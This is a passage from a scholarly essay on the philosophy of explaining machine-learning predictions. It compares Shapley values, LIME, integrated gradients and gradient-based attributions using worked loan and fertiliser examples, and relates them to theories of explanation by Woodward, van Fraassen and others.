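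Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores measure something other than relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva discuss this objection and doubt that the scores could have any meaning that would not mislead people. In the loan example, however, the scores do have such a meaning. If all inputs are equally likely, the model approves every applicant with a guarantor but only half of those without, so lacking a guarantor lowers the chance of approval. The score of −0.125 is the average of this reduction, which applies when the house is unknown, and zero, because lacking a guarantor makes no difference once the house is known.

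The critics have a stronger case against what people have claimed for the method. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who used Shapley values to explain classifiers in 2010 and wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The axiom behind this claim covers only features that never change the expected output, whatever else is known. If "the prediction" means the approval of this applicant, the homeowner is a counterexample, and the claim misdescribes mathematics that is itself sound.

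A loan officer would be wrong to tell the homeowner that the lack of a guarantor influenced her approval, even though the −0.125 is correctly calculated. The officer would be right to say that the model generally favours applicants with guarantors. Marques-Silva and Huang's verdict that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed" holds only if the scores must describe what caused a particular decision. Many people expect that of an explanation of a single decision, so anyone who offers the scores as one should say that they describe only the model's general tendency.

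### Necessity and sufficiency

Woodward requires an explanation to yield the actual outcome and to identify a change that would have led to a different one. Citing the homeowner's ownership of her house meets both requirements, because owning it is enough for approval and losing it would lead to refusal. Citing her lack of a guarantor meets neither, since lacking one is not enough for approval and gaining one would not change the decision.

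Mothilal and colleagues turn these two requirements into matters of degree. They measure necessity by how often a feature's value is a cause of the output, among cases in which both occur. Sufficiency is the probability of the output $y^*$ when someone sets the feature to its value $a$ and lets the others vary:

$$\beta = P(y = y^* \mid x_j \leftarrow a)$$

With all inputs equally likely, $\beta$ is 1 for owning a house and 0.5 for lacking a guarantor. Setting the guarantor entry to 0 lowers the approval rate from 0.75 to 0.5 if it is unknown whether the applicant owns a house, and does not change the rate if the applicant is known to own one. The guarantor entry's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.125. This supports Mothilal and colleagues' view that Shapley values are closer to a measure of sufficiency than of necessity.

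One study tested how well LIME and SHAP scores identify necessary and sufficient features. It took the three features that either method ranked highest for each of 200 test cases in three datasets on income and credit. It then searched for altered inputs that would reverse the prediction, changing only one of the three features to test necessity and any features except that one to test sufficiency.

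In the German credit data, which has 20 features, changing a single top-ranked feature produced the requested reversals less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the 17 features outside the top three produced them almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero in two of the datasets, because the search could nearly always reverse the prediction without changing the top feature.

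The comparison between one feature and 17 is lopsided, and a single feature would rarely guarantee the output of a model that has many. Higher-ranked features were also generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, with one exception in the income data. The results are a good reason not to say that a top-ranked feature decided the case, but they don't show that its score is wrong as an average contribution.

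The choice mattered more in a hospital model with over 200 features that predicted whether a patient would be admitted. LIME gave most importance to the patient's main complaints and SHAP to demographic features. DiCE, a program that searches for varied ways to reverse a prediction, pointed to information from triage. Changing the feature LIME ranked third reversed predictions more often than changing the one it ranked first. LIME's ranking would therefore have misled someone who wanted to know what could have changed an admission.

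### Scores built from guarantees

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé don't want to abandon Shapley values. They keep the formula but replace the expected output with a game that has only two values:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ guarantees the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature now gets credit only when adding it turns a set that doesn't guarantee the output into one that does. An irrelevant feature never does this, so its score is zero. The homeowner's scores become 1 for the house and 0 for the guarantor. In the four-feature tree, $x_1$ gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each.

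The new scores are never negative, so they can't show that a feature's value worked against the output. They also don't depend on how likely the alternatives are. Suppose a model approves all homeowners except those aged 140 or over. Owning a house doesn't guarantee approval by itself, so a 30-year-old homeowner's house and age get 1/2 each. Ordinary Shapley values with real applicants as the reference would give age a score of zero, since no real applicant is that old. Most people who asked why the bank approved the loan would prefer the zero.

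nuSHAP, the program Marques-Silva and colleagues built, avoids this result in practice because it checks guarantees only against a sample of inputs. If the sample contains nobody aged 140, the house alone is enough. But the choice of sample then affects which features count as relevant, much as the choice of reference affects ordinary Shapley values.

They compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits, using the same samples for both programs. They report essentially no correlation between the rankings and treat this as evidence against SHAP. But the two programs calculate different quantities, so the result is evidence against SHAP only if one already accepts guarantees as the standard.

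Logic determines which features are relevant to the output, but scores that respect relevance can still divide the credit differently. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) object that $v_a$ treats all feature sets that fail to guarantee the output as equally uninformative. They propose counting how many inputs with a different output each set rules out, considering only inputs that change no more features than necessary. In their example with three features, any two guarantee the output, so $v_a$ gives each feature 1/3. But changing the first and second features can reverse the output in one way, the first and third in four ways, and the second and third in two. The new Shapley-based scores are therefore in the ratio 5 : 3 : 6.

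Finding the relevant features can also take too long. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that this task is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case. A score that reliably identifies irrelevant features therefore cannot be easy to compute for all models. One can still test a single feature, such as the guarantor, by running the model with its other value. If the output stays the same, changing that feature alone could not have changed the decision, whatever its score, although the feature may still matter in combination with others.

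## Contributions read as predictions of what a change would do

People often use an attribution to guess what would happen if a feature changed, without rerunning the model. For example, someone who sees a large positive score for income may conclude that a higher income would raise the output further. Whether that follows depends on what the score measures. Suppose a model contains the term $3x$, the input has $x = 2$, and the average of $x$ in the data is also 2. The gradient is 3, gradient times input is 6, and the term's difference from its average is 3 × 2 − 3 × 2 = 0.

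All three numbers are correct. The output rises by 3 for each unit of $x$, it would fall by 6 if $x$ were set to zero, and $x$ does not set this input apart from an average one. Raising $x$ to 3 would add 3 to the output. The gradient gives this directly, and a reader who knows that the term is linear can work it out from the 6. The 0 is not enough to work it out, because a term of $300x$ would get the same score. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from the 0 that changing $x$ would make no difference.

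### Sensitivity and contribution in a simulation

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data in which they knew the effect of every feature:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, $X_3$ is uniform between −1 and 2, $X_4$ is 1 with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise 0, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They trained a neural network on 2,000 cases, applied attribution methods to 1,000 others, and sorted the methods into four groups:

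- Prediction-sensitive methods, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change.
- Fixed-reference methods, such as gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, measure an effect relative to a reference built into the method, usually zero.
- Reference-based methods, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference back through the network, let the user choose the reference.
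- Shapley-based methods, such as DeepSHAP and expected gradients, average the results of reference-based methods over many references from the data.

The table shows the results of applying one formula from each group, and integrated gradients with two references, to the equation itself, without noise. The case has $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 2$, $X_3 = 1.5$ and $X_4 = 1$, so the output is 6.25.

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | Sum |
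|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | – |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero as reference | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Integrated gradients, feature means as reference | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Shapley values, all data as reference | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 2.85 |

Gradient times input gives $X_3$ twice what the squared term adds to the output, because it multiplies the value by the slope at 1.5, which is steeper than the slope anywhere between 0 and 1.5. Koenen and Wright likewise found that fixed-reference methods had trouble with non-linear effects.

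They repeated Krishna and colleagues' comparison on the COMPAS data and also found disagreement. They attribute it mainly to how the methods measure effects, including the reference each method uses, and not to some explanations being better than others. To support this, they simulated data with 12 features that had additive effects and trained 200 networks for each setting. For each feature, they calculated the correlation between its true effects and its scores across 1,000 cases. With the usual data preparation, the correlations were high for the reference-based and Shapley-based methods. The correlations for the gradient and SmoothGrad varied widely around zero for continuous features and were strongly negative for binary features.

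The gradient could hardly do well on this test, because a linear term's slope is the same in every case while its contribution varies. In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features had any effect, and Koenen and Wright checked whether each method ranked those 10 first. The gradient did so almost perfectly for linear effects, while methods that used the feature means as a single reference did much worse. The gradient is therefore one of the best methods for finding which features a model relies on, even though it is one of the worst for measuring their contributions.

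The claim about the main cause of disagreement goes beyond the evidence. Correlation ignores any constant that a method adds to all of a feature's scores, and for a linear term, changing the reference only adds such a constant. The high correlations therefore show that the methods agree apart from such constants. Koenen and Wright also acknowledge that their data had no correlated features or interactions, which were the sources of disagreement in the hiring model and the stone block. A simulation without them can't show how much they matter in real data.

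### Each method as a fit to different changes

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a more general account of why methods disagree. They show that eight methods all do the same thing, which is to fit a simple linear model $g$ to the original model $f$ for inputs in some neighbourhood of the case $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

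Here $\xi$ is a random alteration of the input and $\ell$ is a penalty for any mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The scores are the weights of the best-fitting $g$. The methods differ only in how they alter the input and whether they match outputs or slopes.

| Alteration of the input | Methods that match outputs | Methods that match slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Add random amounts to the features | C-LIME | SmoothGrad, and the gradient as the amounts shrink to nothing |
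| Scale the whole input towards zero | – | Integrated gradients, and gradient times input as the scaling shrinks to nothing |
| Set some features to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | – |

C-LIME is a variant of LIME for continuous features, and occlusion removes one feature at a time.

The model $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$ shows how two fits can both be good. The gradient is 2 and integrated gradients, with a reference of zero, gives 1. Used as slopes from the point (1, 1), they make these predictions:

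| Change to $x$ | Prediction with slope 2 | Prediction with slope 1 | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise to 1.1 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Lower to 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is better for the small change and integrated gradients for the large one. Han and colleagues prove that no method avoids this trade-off. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as big as the distance between $f$ and the nearest linear model. They define that distance as the best linear model's largest error. If $f$ is itself linear, the distance is zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere.

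They checked this on data about countries' life expectancy and applicants for home equity credit. For 100 cases, they changed the features that each method had ranked lowest and measured how far the output moved, counting a small movement as success. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. A benchmark that alters inputs in one of these ways will therefore favour the methods that alter them the same way.

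This helps the pluralist by making precise how the methods answer different questions. Each attribution is fitted to the effects of a certain range of changes, so two attributions fitted to different ranges need not conflict. But Han and colleagues also think some methods are better than others. They propose that if the original model is linear, a method should return the model's weights. For $3x$ at $x = 2$, the gradient returns the weight, 3, but gradient times input returns 6 and so fails the test. They suggest correcting integrated gradients by leaving out the final multiplication by the input, which would turn its scores into average slopes.

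Koenen and Wright's test would give the opposite result on the same example. They hold that ideal scores for a linear model should be proportional to the weight times the feature's value, so 6 passes and 3 fails. Both tests are reasonable, since predicting changes requires the weight and dividing up the output requires the product, so neither result shows that the other score is false.

### One score for two opposite effects

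Pluralism gives less protection once somebody uses a score to predict a particular change. Suppose two models predict how much fertiliser adds to a field's yield, in tonnes, from the dose $x$. A farmer currently uses a dose of 1. The models are

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

| Dose | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.88 |

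With an unfertilised field as the reference, every complete method gives the dose a score of +1 in both models, since none of the difference can be attributed to another feature. The score correctly explains why this field yields a tonne more than an unfertilised one. It also depends on the model's outputs, unlike a saliency map that stays the same whatever the model's parameters are and so can't be used to answer any question about the model.

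Now the farmer asks what 10% more fertiliser would do. The first model predicts a gain of 0.1 tonnes and the second a loss of 0.12. If the farmer takes the +1 to mean that more fertiliser would help, the conclusion is true only of the first model, and the farmer can't tell from the score which model it came from. The pluralist can still defend the +1 as an answer to the question about the unfertilised field. But the question about 10% more has only one true answer for each model, whatever reference or formula is chosen.

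A second reference would help, but only because it adds another output. With a reference dose of 0.5, the scores are 0.5 and 0, so they now distinguish the models. When a model has only one feature, each of these scores is the difference between two outputs, and the farmer could learn more by running the model at 1.1.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the farmer's problem is general. Their main theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity is additivity applied to models instead of games, so a feature with its own separate term gets that term's score.

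Suppose someone has a rule for answering a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near $x$ from the attribution alone. The question might be whether the output rises with the dose. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of giving a yes when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is its chance of giving a no when the true answer is no, both for the model on which it does worst. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

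A person who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would also reach 1.

The theorem requires the class of possible models to be rich enough that a model's behaviour near $x$ places no limit on its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem also requires the reference to lie at least partly outside the region near $x$ that the question concerns.

The proof follows the fertiliser example. Whatever behaviour the model has near $x$, one can change the model elsewhere to give its average output over the reference, and therefore the score, any value. So there are always two models with the same attribution and opposite answers to the question. The rule receives the same scores for both, so it answers yes with the same probability $p$ for each. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$.

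This is a worst-case result, so attributions of trained models may still be better than a coin toss on average. Someone who knows more about the model can also do better. If the farmer knew that the model was linear, a score of +1 for a dose one unit above the reference would tell them that the slope is 1. The theorem applies when someone has only the scores and the model could be almost any function, which is close to the position of somebody explaining a large neural network.

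Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to three tasks: describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features, and advising people, like the farmer, on how to get a different decision. As an example of finding spurious features, suppose a medical model's output depends on an X-ray's brightness $x$ as $4x(1 - x)$. At $x = 1$, with a reference of 0, brightness gets a score of zero because the output is 0 at both points. An engineer might conclude that the model ignores brightness, though darkening the image by a tenth would raise the output from 0 to 0.36.

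A nonzero score from integrated gradients or interventional Shapley values does show that the model uses the feature somewhere, though not necessarily near this input, as with the guarantor entry in the loan model.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the task concretely and then running the model many times on the relevant inputs. They conclude that this can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

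The farmer's question takes one extra run. Broader questions take more, but one can calculate how many. Suppose someone wants to know how often a random increase of up to 10% in a feature raises the output. They try $n$ random increases and count the successes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the observed share is within $\epsilon$ of the true share with at least 95% probability if

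$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2\epsilon^2}$$

That comes to 738 trials for a margin of five percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of one. The number does not depend on the model's complexity or number of features. Each trial takes two runs, one before the increase and one after, unless all the trials start from the same input. A loan model can complete these runs in seconds, but a large language model would need a lot of computation. The estimate also covers only the kinds of increases sampled, and it can miss rare exceptions.

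### What else one needs to know

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the pessimistic results to other kinds of explanation. It starts with all the functions that a model could be and keeps those that give the right output for the case in question. The paper calls an explanation informative if keeping only the functions that would also get that explanation makes this set less complex. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

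By this standard, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative about differentiable functions, as are SHAP scores and anchors (rules that are enough to secure a prediction) about decision trees. Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation also holds for nearby inputs. They therefore doubt that current methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, though they note that lawyers still debate what such rights require.

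"Meaningless" is too strong. The gradient of the second fertiliser model at a dose of 1 is −1, which is a true fact about the model and enough to rule out the first one. In their own terms, the gradient is non-trivial, because it excludes at least one function. The farmer's problem is that a slope at exactly 1 implies nothing about 1.1 unless there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. If the second derivative is never larger than $M$ in either direction, then for a change of $h$,

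$$\big|\,g(x + h) - g(x) - g'(x)\,h\,\big| \le \tfrac12 M h^2$$

For the second model, $M$ is 4. The gradient predicts a yield of 0.90 at a dose of 1.1, and the limit on the error is 0.02. The model's output is 0.88.

A limit of this kind can also make the +1 useful. The +1 means that the average slope between doses of 0 and 1 is 1, and the slope at a dose of 1 can differ from that average by at most $M/2$. If the developer could guarantee that $M$ was below 2, the farmer could be sure that a slightly larger dose would raise the predicted yield. Günther and colleagues prove similar results, showing that gradients become informative when the model's slopes and curvature are small enough, and that SHAP scores become informative for shallow trees. They suggest that developers disclose such properties, or attest that an explanation holds for a whole region around the input.

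*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares attributions for features inside trained language models with the effects of altering those features. A sparse autoencoder re-describes a model's internal activity as a large number of separate features, which researchers can alter or switch off. Attributions predicted the effects of small alterations. At five times that scale, the actual effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size in most cases. The attributions were still useful for deciding which features to switch off. For every combination of model and task, the features chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation. A researcher could reasonably use such scores to choose an experiment, but not to predict its result when the change is large.

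### Why Woodward requires a generalisation

Woodward's theory requires an explanation to include a generalisation that gives the right outcome for at least one changed value. A complete attribution with a single reference meets a small part of this requirement, since subtracting the sum of the scores from the actual output gives the output if all the features had their reference values. The individual scores need not match the effect of any such change, as the stone block's Shapley values showed.

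White and d'Avila Garcez make a similar point about KernelSHAP. Like their own method, CLEAR, it fits a regression equation, but its coefficients are Shapley values and so don't directly give the effect of changing a feature. If a consultant tells the farmer, based on the +1, that the second model predicts a higher yield from more fertiliser, the consultant has answered a what-if question incorrectly. An interventionist would call the attribution wrong in that use, however carefully it was calculated.

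The farmer would do better with the equation $3x - 2x^2$, which gives the predicted yield for every dose. White and d'Avila Garcez criticize single counterfactual instances because they do not show the form of a feature's effect or its interactions with other features, and a score does not show these either. They accept that an accurate equation may be too complicated for a bank's customers, and would give a data scientist more detail. A customer who gets only the most important features has a less complete explanation, and should not use it to predict what a change would do.

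Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, adapts Woodward's definition to models that are too complicated to read. The generalisation in an explanation need only match the model's outputs within a chosen margin. He concludes that saliency maps and lists of feature importance are not full explanations, because they show which features matter but not how. They can still help find faults. If a saliency map shows that an image classifier uses fingers to recognise a tench, the training photographs probably mostly showed people holding the fish.

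Buijsman also objects that SHAP and LIME don't let people specify a contrast and instead use the average output. Shapley values can in principle use a chosen contrast, since Merrick and Taly compared the rejected loan with accepted applicants. But choosing the reference still provides only a comparison, not a rule for other cases.

People seem to supply the missing rule themselves. Buijsman cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people drew general, usually incorrect, conclusions from several Shapley explanations of single cases. He also cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that compared rules with examples. Participants who saw two counterfactual examples for each decision did no better than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor behind a decision, but no better at predicting what the system would do. Van der Waa and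 colleagues suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each covered a single decision.

### Better and worse among true explanations

Several explanations can be true without being equally good. On Buijsman's account, an explanation is deeper if its generalisation is more accurate, covers more cases or uses more abstract variables. He borrows an example from Woodward in which a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet object, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers other shades of red.

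In the second fertiliser model, the current dose yields a tonne more than no fertiliser, a slightly larger dose would yield less, and the yield rises up to a dose of 0.75 and falls after that. The third claim is the deepest because it covers every dose. A pluralist can accept this and still hold that all three are correct.

Buijsman includes abstraction because covering more cases doesn't by itself make an explanation good. A complete list of inputs and outputs would be perfectly accurate and cover every case, but it would hardly help anyone understand the model. He describes a classifier that labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana. "Because the image is mostly yellow" is a better explanation than a list of yellow pixels, provided that it also holds for other images. The classifier labelled the same photograph correctly when the shovel was red or blue, which supports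 the explanation but doesn't show that it holds for yellow images in general.

### Claims that need stronger evidence

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims about language models by the evidence they need, using Judea Pearl's three levels. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Finding that some internal activity accompanies refusals establishes an association. Replacing that activity and seeing the refusal rate change establishes the intervention's effect for the prompts tested. The third level is a counterfactual claim about one case, for example that a given change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had got past its safeguards. Evidence for a claim at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

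Attributions fit this scheme quite well. The conditional score for lifting in the first hiring model was evidence of an association. An interventional Shapley value averages the effects of many interventions over references and orders, so it doesn't answer the farmer's question, which is about one change in one case.

Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state which hypotheses their evidence can't tell apart. They give the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, someone who has only the score of +1 can't tell the two fertiliser models apart, but a run at a dose of 1.1 distinguishes them. Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims about a language model's internal activity are mostly impossible to verify without controlled supervision. Claims about the inputs of a deterministic model are easier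 to check, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the case with one input changed.

That run shows only what the model would output. *FADO* (2026) distinguishes whether a feature helps to predict an outcome from whether changing it in the world would change the outcome, and presents a method for estimating the latter. If farmers in the training data had used the largest doses on their poorest soil, the second model might predict 0.88 tonnes at a dose of 1.1 even though more fertiliser would have raised this field's yield. To find out what more fertiliser would do, the farmer would need a field trial or data that accounted for soil quality.

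## Whether every attribution is correct relative to some question

A pluralist defends a disputed attribution by finding a question to which it is the correct answer. For example, the farmer's score of +1 is correct when the comparison is with an unfertilised field. This defence means little if someone can find such a question for any list of scores, which for some models takes one line of algebra.

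In a linear model, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give feature $i$ a score of $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $r$ is the reference. Suppose someone would like the scores to be $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$. If no weight is zero, they can solve for a reference that produces them:

$$r_i = x_i - \frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

Suppose a lender's model doubles an applicant's years in their current job and adds their salary in tens of thousands of euros, so the weights are 2 and 1. For an applicant with three years in the job and a salary of 40,000 euros, the input is (3, 4) and the output is 10.

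| Scores wanted: job, salary | Reference that gives them | Output for the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1, 9 | (2.5, −5) | 0 |
| −20, 30 | (13, −26) | 0 |
| 9, −9 | (−1.5, 13) | 10 |

The first three references have the same output, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one of those rows over the others. Any two numbers that add up to 10 are correct scores relative to some reference with an output of 0.

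Other models leave less freedom. Suppose a model multiplies its two features, both of which equal 1. No single reference gives each feature a Shapley value of 1. Equal scores require equal reference values, whose product can't be negative, but scores that add up to 2 require a reference output of −1. A mixture of references can give these scores. The reference (1, −1) gives scores of 0 and 2, and (−1, 1) gives 2 and 0. Merrick and Taly proved that Shapley values average over references, so an equal mixture of the two gives 1 and 1.

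If a model has only a few possible inputs, some scores can't occur under any reference. The bank model that approves anyone with a house or a guarantor has four possible inputs. With these as references, the homeowner's scores for her house and her missing guarantor were 1 and 0, 0.5 and −0.5, or 0 and 0. Every mixture of these references therefore gives the missing guarantor a score between −0.5 and 0, and the claim that lacking a guarantor helped her get the loan is false under all of them. So not every attribution is correct relative to some reference, but a model with many numerical features rules out far fewer than this one.

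### Kitcher and Salmon's objection

Philosophers have had a similar argument about van Fraassen's theory of why-questions. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1997, first published in 1987), Kitcher and Salmon objected that without limits on relevance, the theory becomes "anything goes". Given any two truths, one can define a relation that holds between them, so the first counts as an answer to why the second is true.

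Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, recount Kitcher and Salmon's example. Someone asks why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and takes the relevance relation to be astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets could then answer the question. Kitcher and Salmon thought that one should reject the question, because twentieth-century science doesn't recognise astral influence. They concluded that van Fraassen couldn't reject it, and that on his theory "almost anything can explain almost anything".

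Lloyd and Anderson, who credit the point to Alan Richardson, reply that van Fraassen had already limited relevance in two stages. Accepted scientific theories determine which factors are relevant, and the interests of the person asking select only from those. He would therefore reject the question about Kennedy too. In their view, Kitcher and Salmon went wrong by asking how van Fraassen would evaluate the astrological answer. A true description of the planets would pass his evaluation because it doesn't contradict anything we know, but nobody needs to evaluate answers to a question they should reject. Cani (2016) also argues in *The Pragmatics of explanation* that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

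Kitcher and Salmon argued that if van Fraassen added constraints, he would have to admit that theories can have an objective virtue besides agreeing with the phenomena, which he would not accept. Lloyd and Anderson answer that scientists can find out what is objectively relevant only through the theories they accept. Believing in a deeper kind of relevance wouldn't change which questions scientists reject or which answers they give.

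They illustrate this with a group of people of whom only one developed lung cancer. Bill asks for an explanation in terms of smoking history. Jane's biomedical theory counts smoking as relevant, so she answers that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick believes smoking is irrelevant, but if he believes it because of a tarot reading, he can't reject the question and can only say that he doesn't know the answer. If he had a justified scientific theory on which smoking was irrelevant, he could reject it.

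The reply implies that people with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence ought not to reject the question about Kennedy, and Lloyd and Anderson accept this awkward consequence. It is less of a problem for a machine learning model, because anyone who can run the model can check whether a feature affects the output. A customer who merely doubts that salary mattered is in Dick's position, but an auditor who has changed the salary and seen no change in the output has good grounds for rejecting the score given to salary.

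The reply also rules out the crudest way to justify an attribution, which is to invent a formula that returns whatever scores one wants, because such a formula doesn't correspond to any relation between the features and the output. But it doesn't rule out the reference (2.5, −5). Salary and time in the job do affect the lender's model, and the formula is an ordinary one. Only the contrast is chosen to produce the desired scores, and van Fraassen's limit on relevant factors doesn't restrict the contrast. The resulting scores are also better than the astrological explanation in one respect, since they correctly describe how the model treats two inputs, though it remains unclear why anyone should care about the second input.

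### Features that the model ignores

Suppose the lender's form also asks for the applicant's star sign, and the model ignores it. The star sign's weight is zero, so its score is zero under every reference. Using the formula to find a reference that gives any other score would require dividing by zero.

This limit comes from Woodward's theory, since no intervention on the star sign changes the output. Lipton's Difference Condition, which applies only to causes, implies the same limit. Van Fraassen's theory doesn't, because it also allows evidence as a relevance relation. If applicants with one star sign happened to have higher salaries, the star sign could have a nonzero conditional Shapley value, like lifting ability in the hiring model.

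A pluralist might therefore use Woodward's theory for causal questions and also accept other kinds of explanation. Jansson (2014), in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, shows that this combination is harder to defend than it looks. Her example is the dispute about Newton's theory of gravity. Leibniz denied that the theory explained the planets' motions, because it gave no acceptable cause and seemed to require bodies to act on each other at a distance. Newton admitted that he hadn't found the cause of gravity but still held that his laws explained the motions.

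On a causal theory of explanation, Newton's position makes no sense, because someone who suspends judgement about the causes should also suspend judgement about the explanation. Newton could perhaps still say how one body would move if the mass of another changed, but Woodward counts only changes that an intervention produces, and his definition of an intervention already refers to causal paths between variables. Jansson concludes that Newton lacked the causal knowledge needed to claim that the laws supported the right kind of what-if statement.

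The obvious remedy is to let laws explain independently of causes, but Jansson thinks this threatens one of the main reasons for adopting a causal theory, its account of why explanations run in one direction. The same laws allow one to calculate the mass of a central body from the motion of a body that orbits it, yet almost everyone agrees that the orbit doesn't explain the mass. A causal theory accounts for this by pointing out that the orbit doesn't cause the mass. If non-causal explanations are also allowed, this shows only that the orbit doesn't explain the mass causally.

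The same difficulty arises for the star sign. Someone who accepts evidence as a second kind of explanatory relation cannot reject a nonzero conditional score just because the star sign has no influence on the output. The lack of influence shows only that the score is false as a claim about causes. The score therefore must be zero only if the person has said that they are explaining what influenced the output.

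Jansson also thinks a theory of explanation should make sense of disputes as well as settle them. Causal theories can make sense of the dispute over suppressor variables, because its two sides were explaining different things. They have more trouble with the stone block, because nothing in Woodward's theory corresponds to a disagreement about how to divide the credit. Jansson allows that a causal theorist may be able to explain away an apparent dispute, and for the block the theorist can do so by pointing out that the question of how to divide the credit rests on a false presupposition.

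### References that could be real

The scores of 1 and 9 require a comparison with someone who has a salary of −50,000 euros. No one could have that salary, so one might exclude such references. If applicants have between 0 and 20 years in their jobs and earn between 10,000 and 100,000 euros, the score for salary must lie between −6 and 3, so 9 is impossible.

Woodward's theory doesn't support this exclusion. In a passage that Jansson quotes, Woodward allows interventions that are only conceptually possible. We can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to the tides if someone doubled the size of the moon's orbit and changed nothing else, and that is enough for Woodward, even if no physical process could make that change. Someone could actually enter −5 as a salary, just as the clerk in the bank example enters impossible values, so Woodward's theory allows that intervention too.

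Contrastive theories give partial support. Miller's "but" questions compare two actual cases, so asking why this applicant got 10 points but another got 0 requires another applicant. No one with a salary of −50,000 euros has applied, so there is no such applicant to compare with. The question can still be asked about the model alone once somebody has entered (2.5, −5), because the model has then given both outputs. An engineer looking for faults might have good reason to make that comparison.

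Van Fraassen's theory also excludes the reference (−1.5, 13) in the last row of the first table, because there is no difference to explain, as with the two flats at the same rent. But this rules out only lists of scores that add up to zero.

Even together, these conditions allow many different attributions. Suppose the lender requires 12 points. It refuses the applicant, who has 10, and accepts two others, who each have exactly 12.

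| Successful applicant | Score for job | Score for salary |
|---|---|---|
| Five years in the job, 20,000 euros | −4 | +2 |
| Two years in the job, 80,000 euros | +2 | −4 |

Both references are real people who only just passed, and they differ from the refused applicant in the way the question presupposes. But a notice based on the first would cite the applicant's short time in the job as the reason for refusal, while one based on the second would cite the salary. A lender that prefers not to mention one of these reasons can give the other without saying anything false.

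### Whether someone has to be asking

The pluralist doesn't need to hold that a comparison explains something only if a person wants to know about it. Van Fraassen's theory includes a version of this requirement, since the asker's interests select among the relevant factors. But if the requirement decides whether the scores explain anything at all, it leads to contextualism.

Pincock (2022), in *Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation*, argues that someone can believe in many relations of explanatory relevance and still accept what he calls invariantism, the view that context has no substantial role in fixing what is a genuine explanation. He combines the two by saying that the object of an explanation is always a contrast, and that contrasts come in different types. Much of what seemed to depend on the audience then depends on the contrast instead. His example is the debate between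 natural theology and natural selection about the structure of honeycombs.

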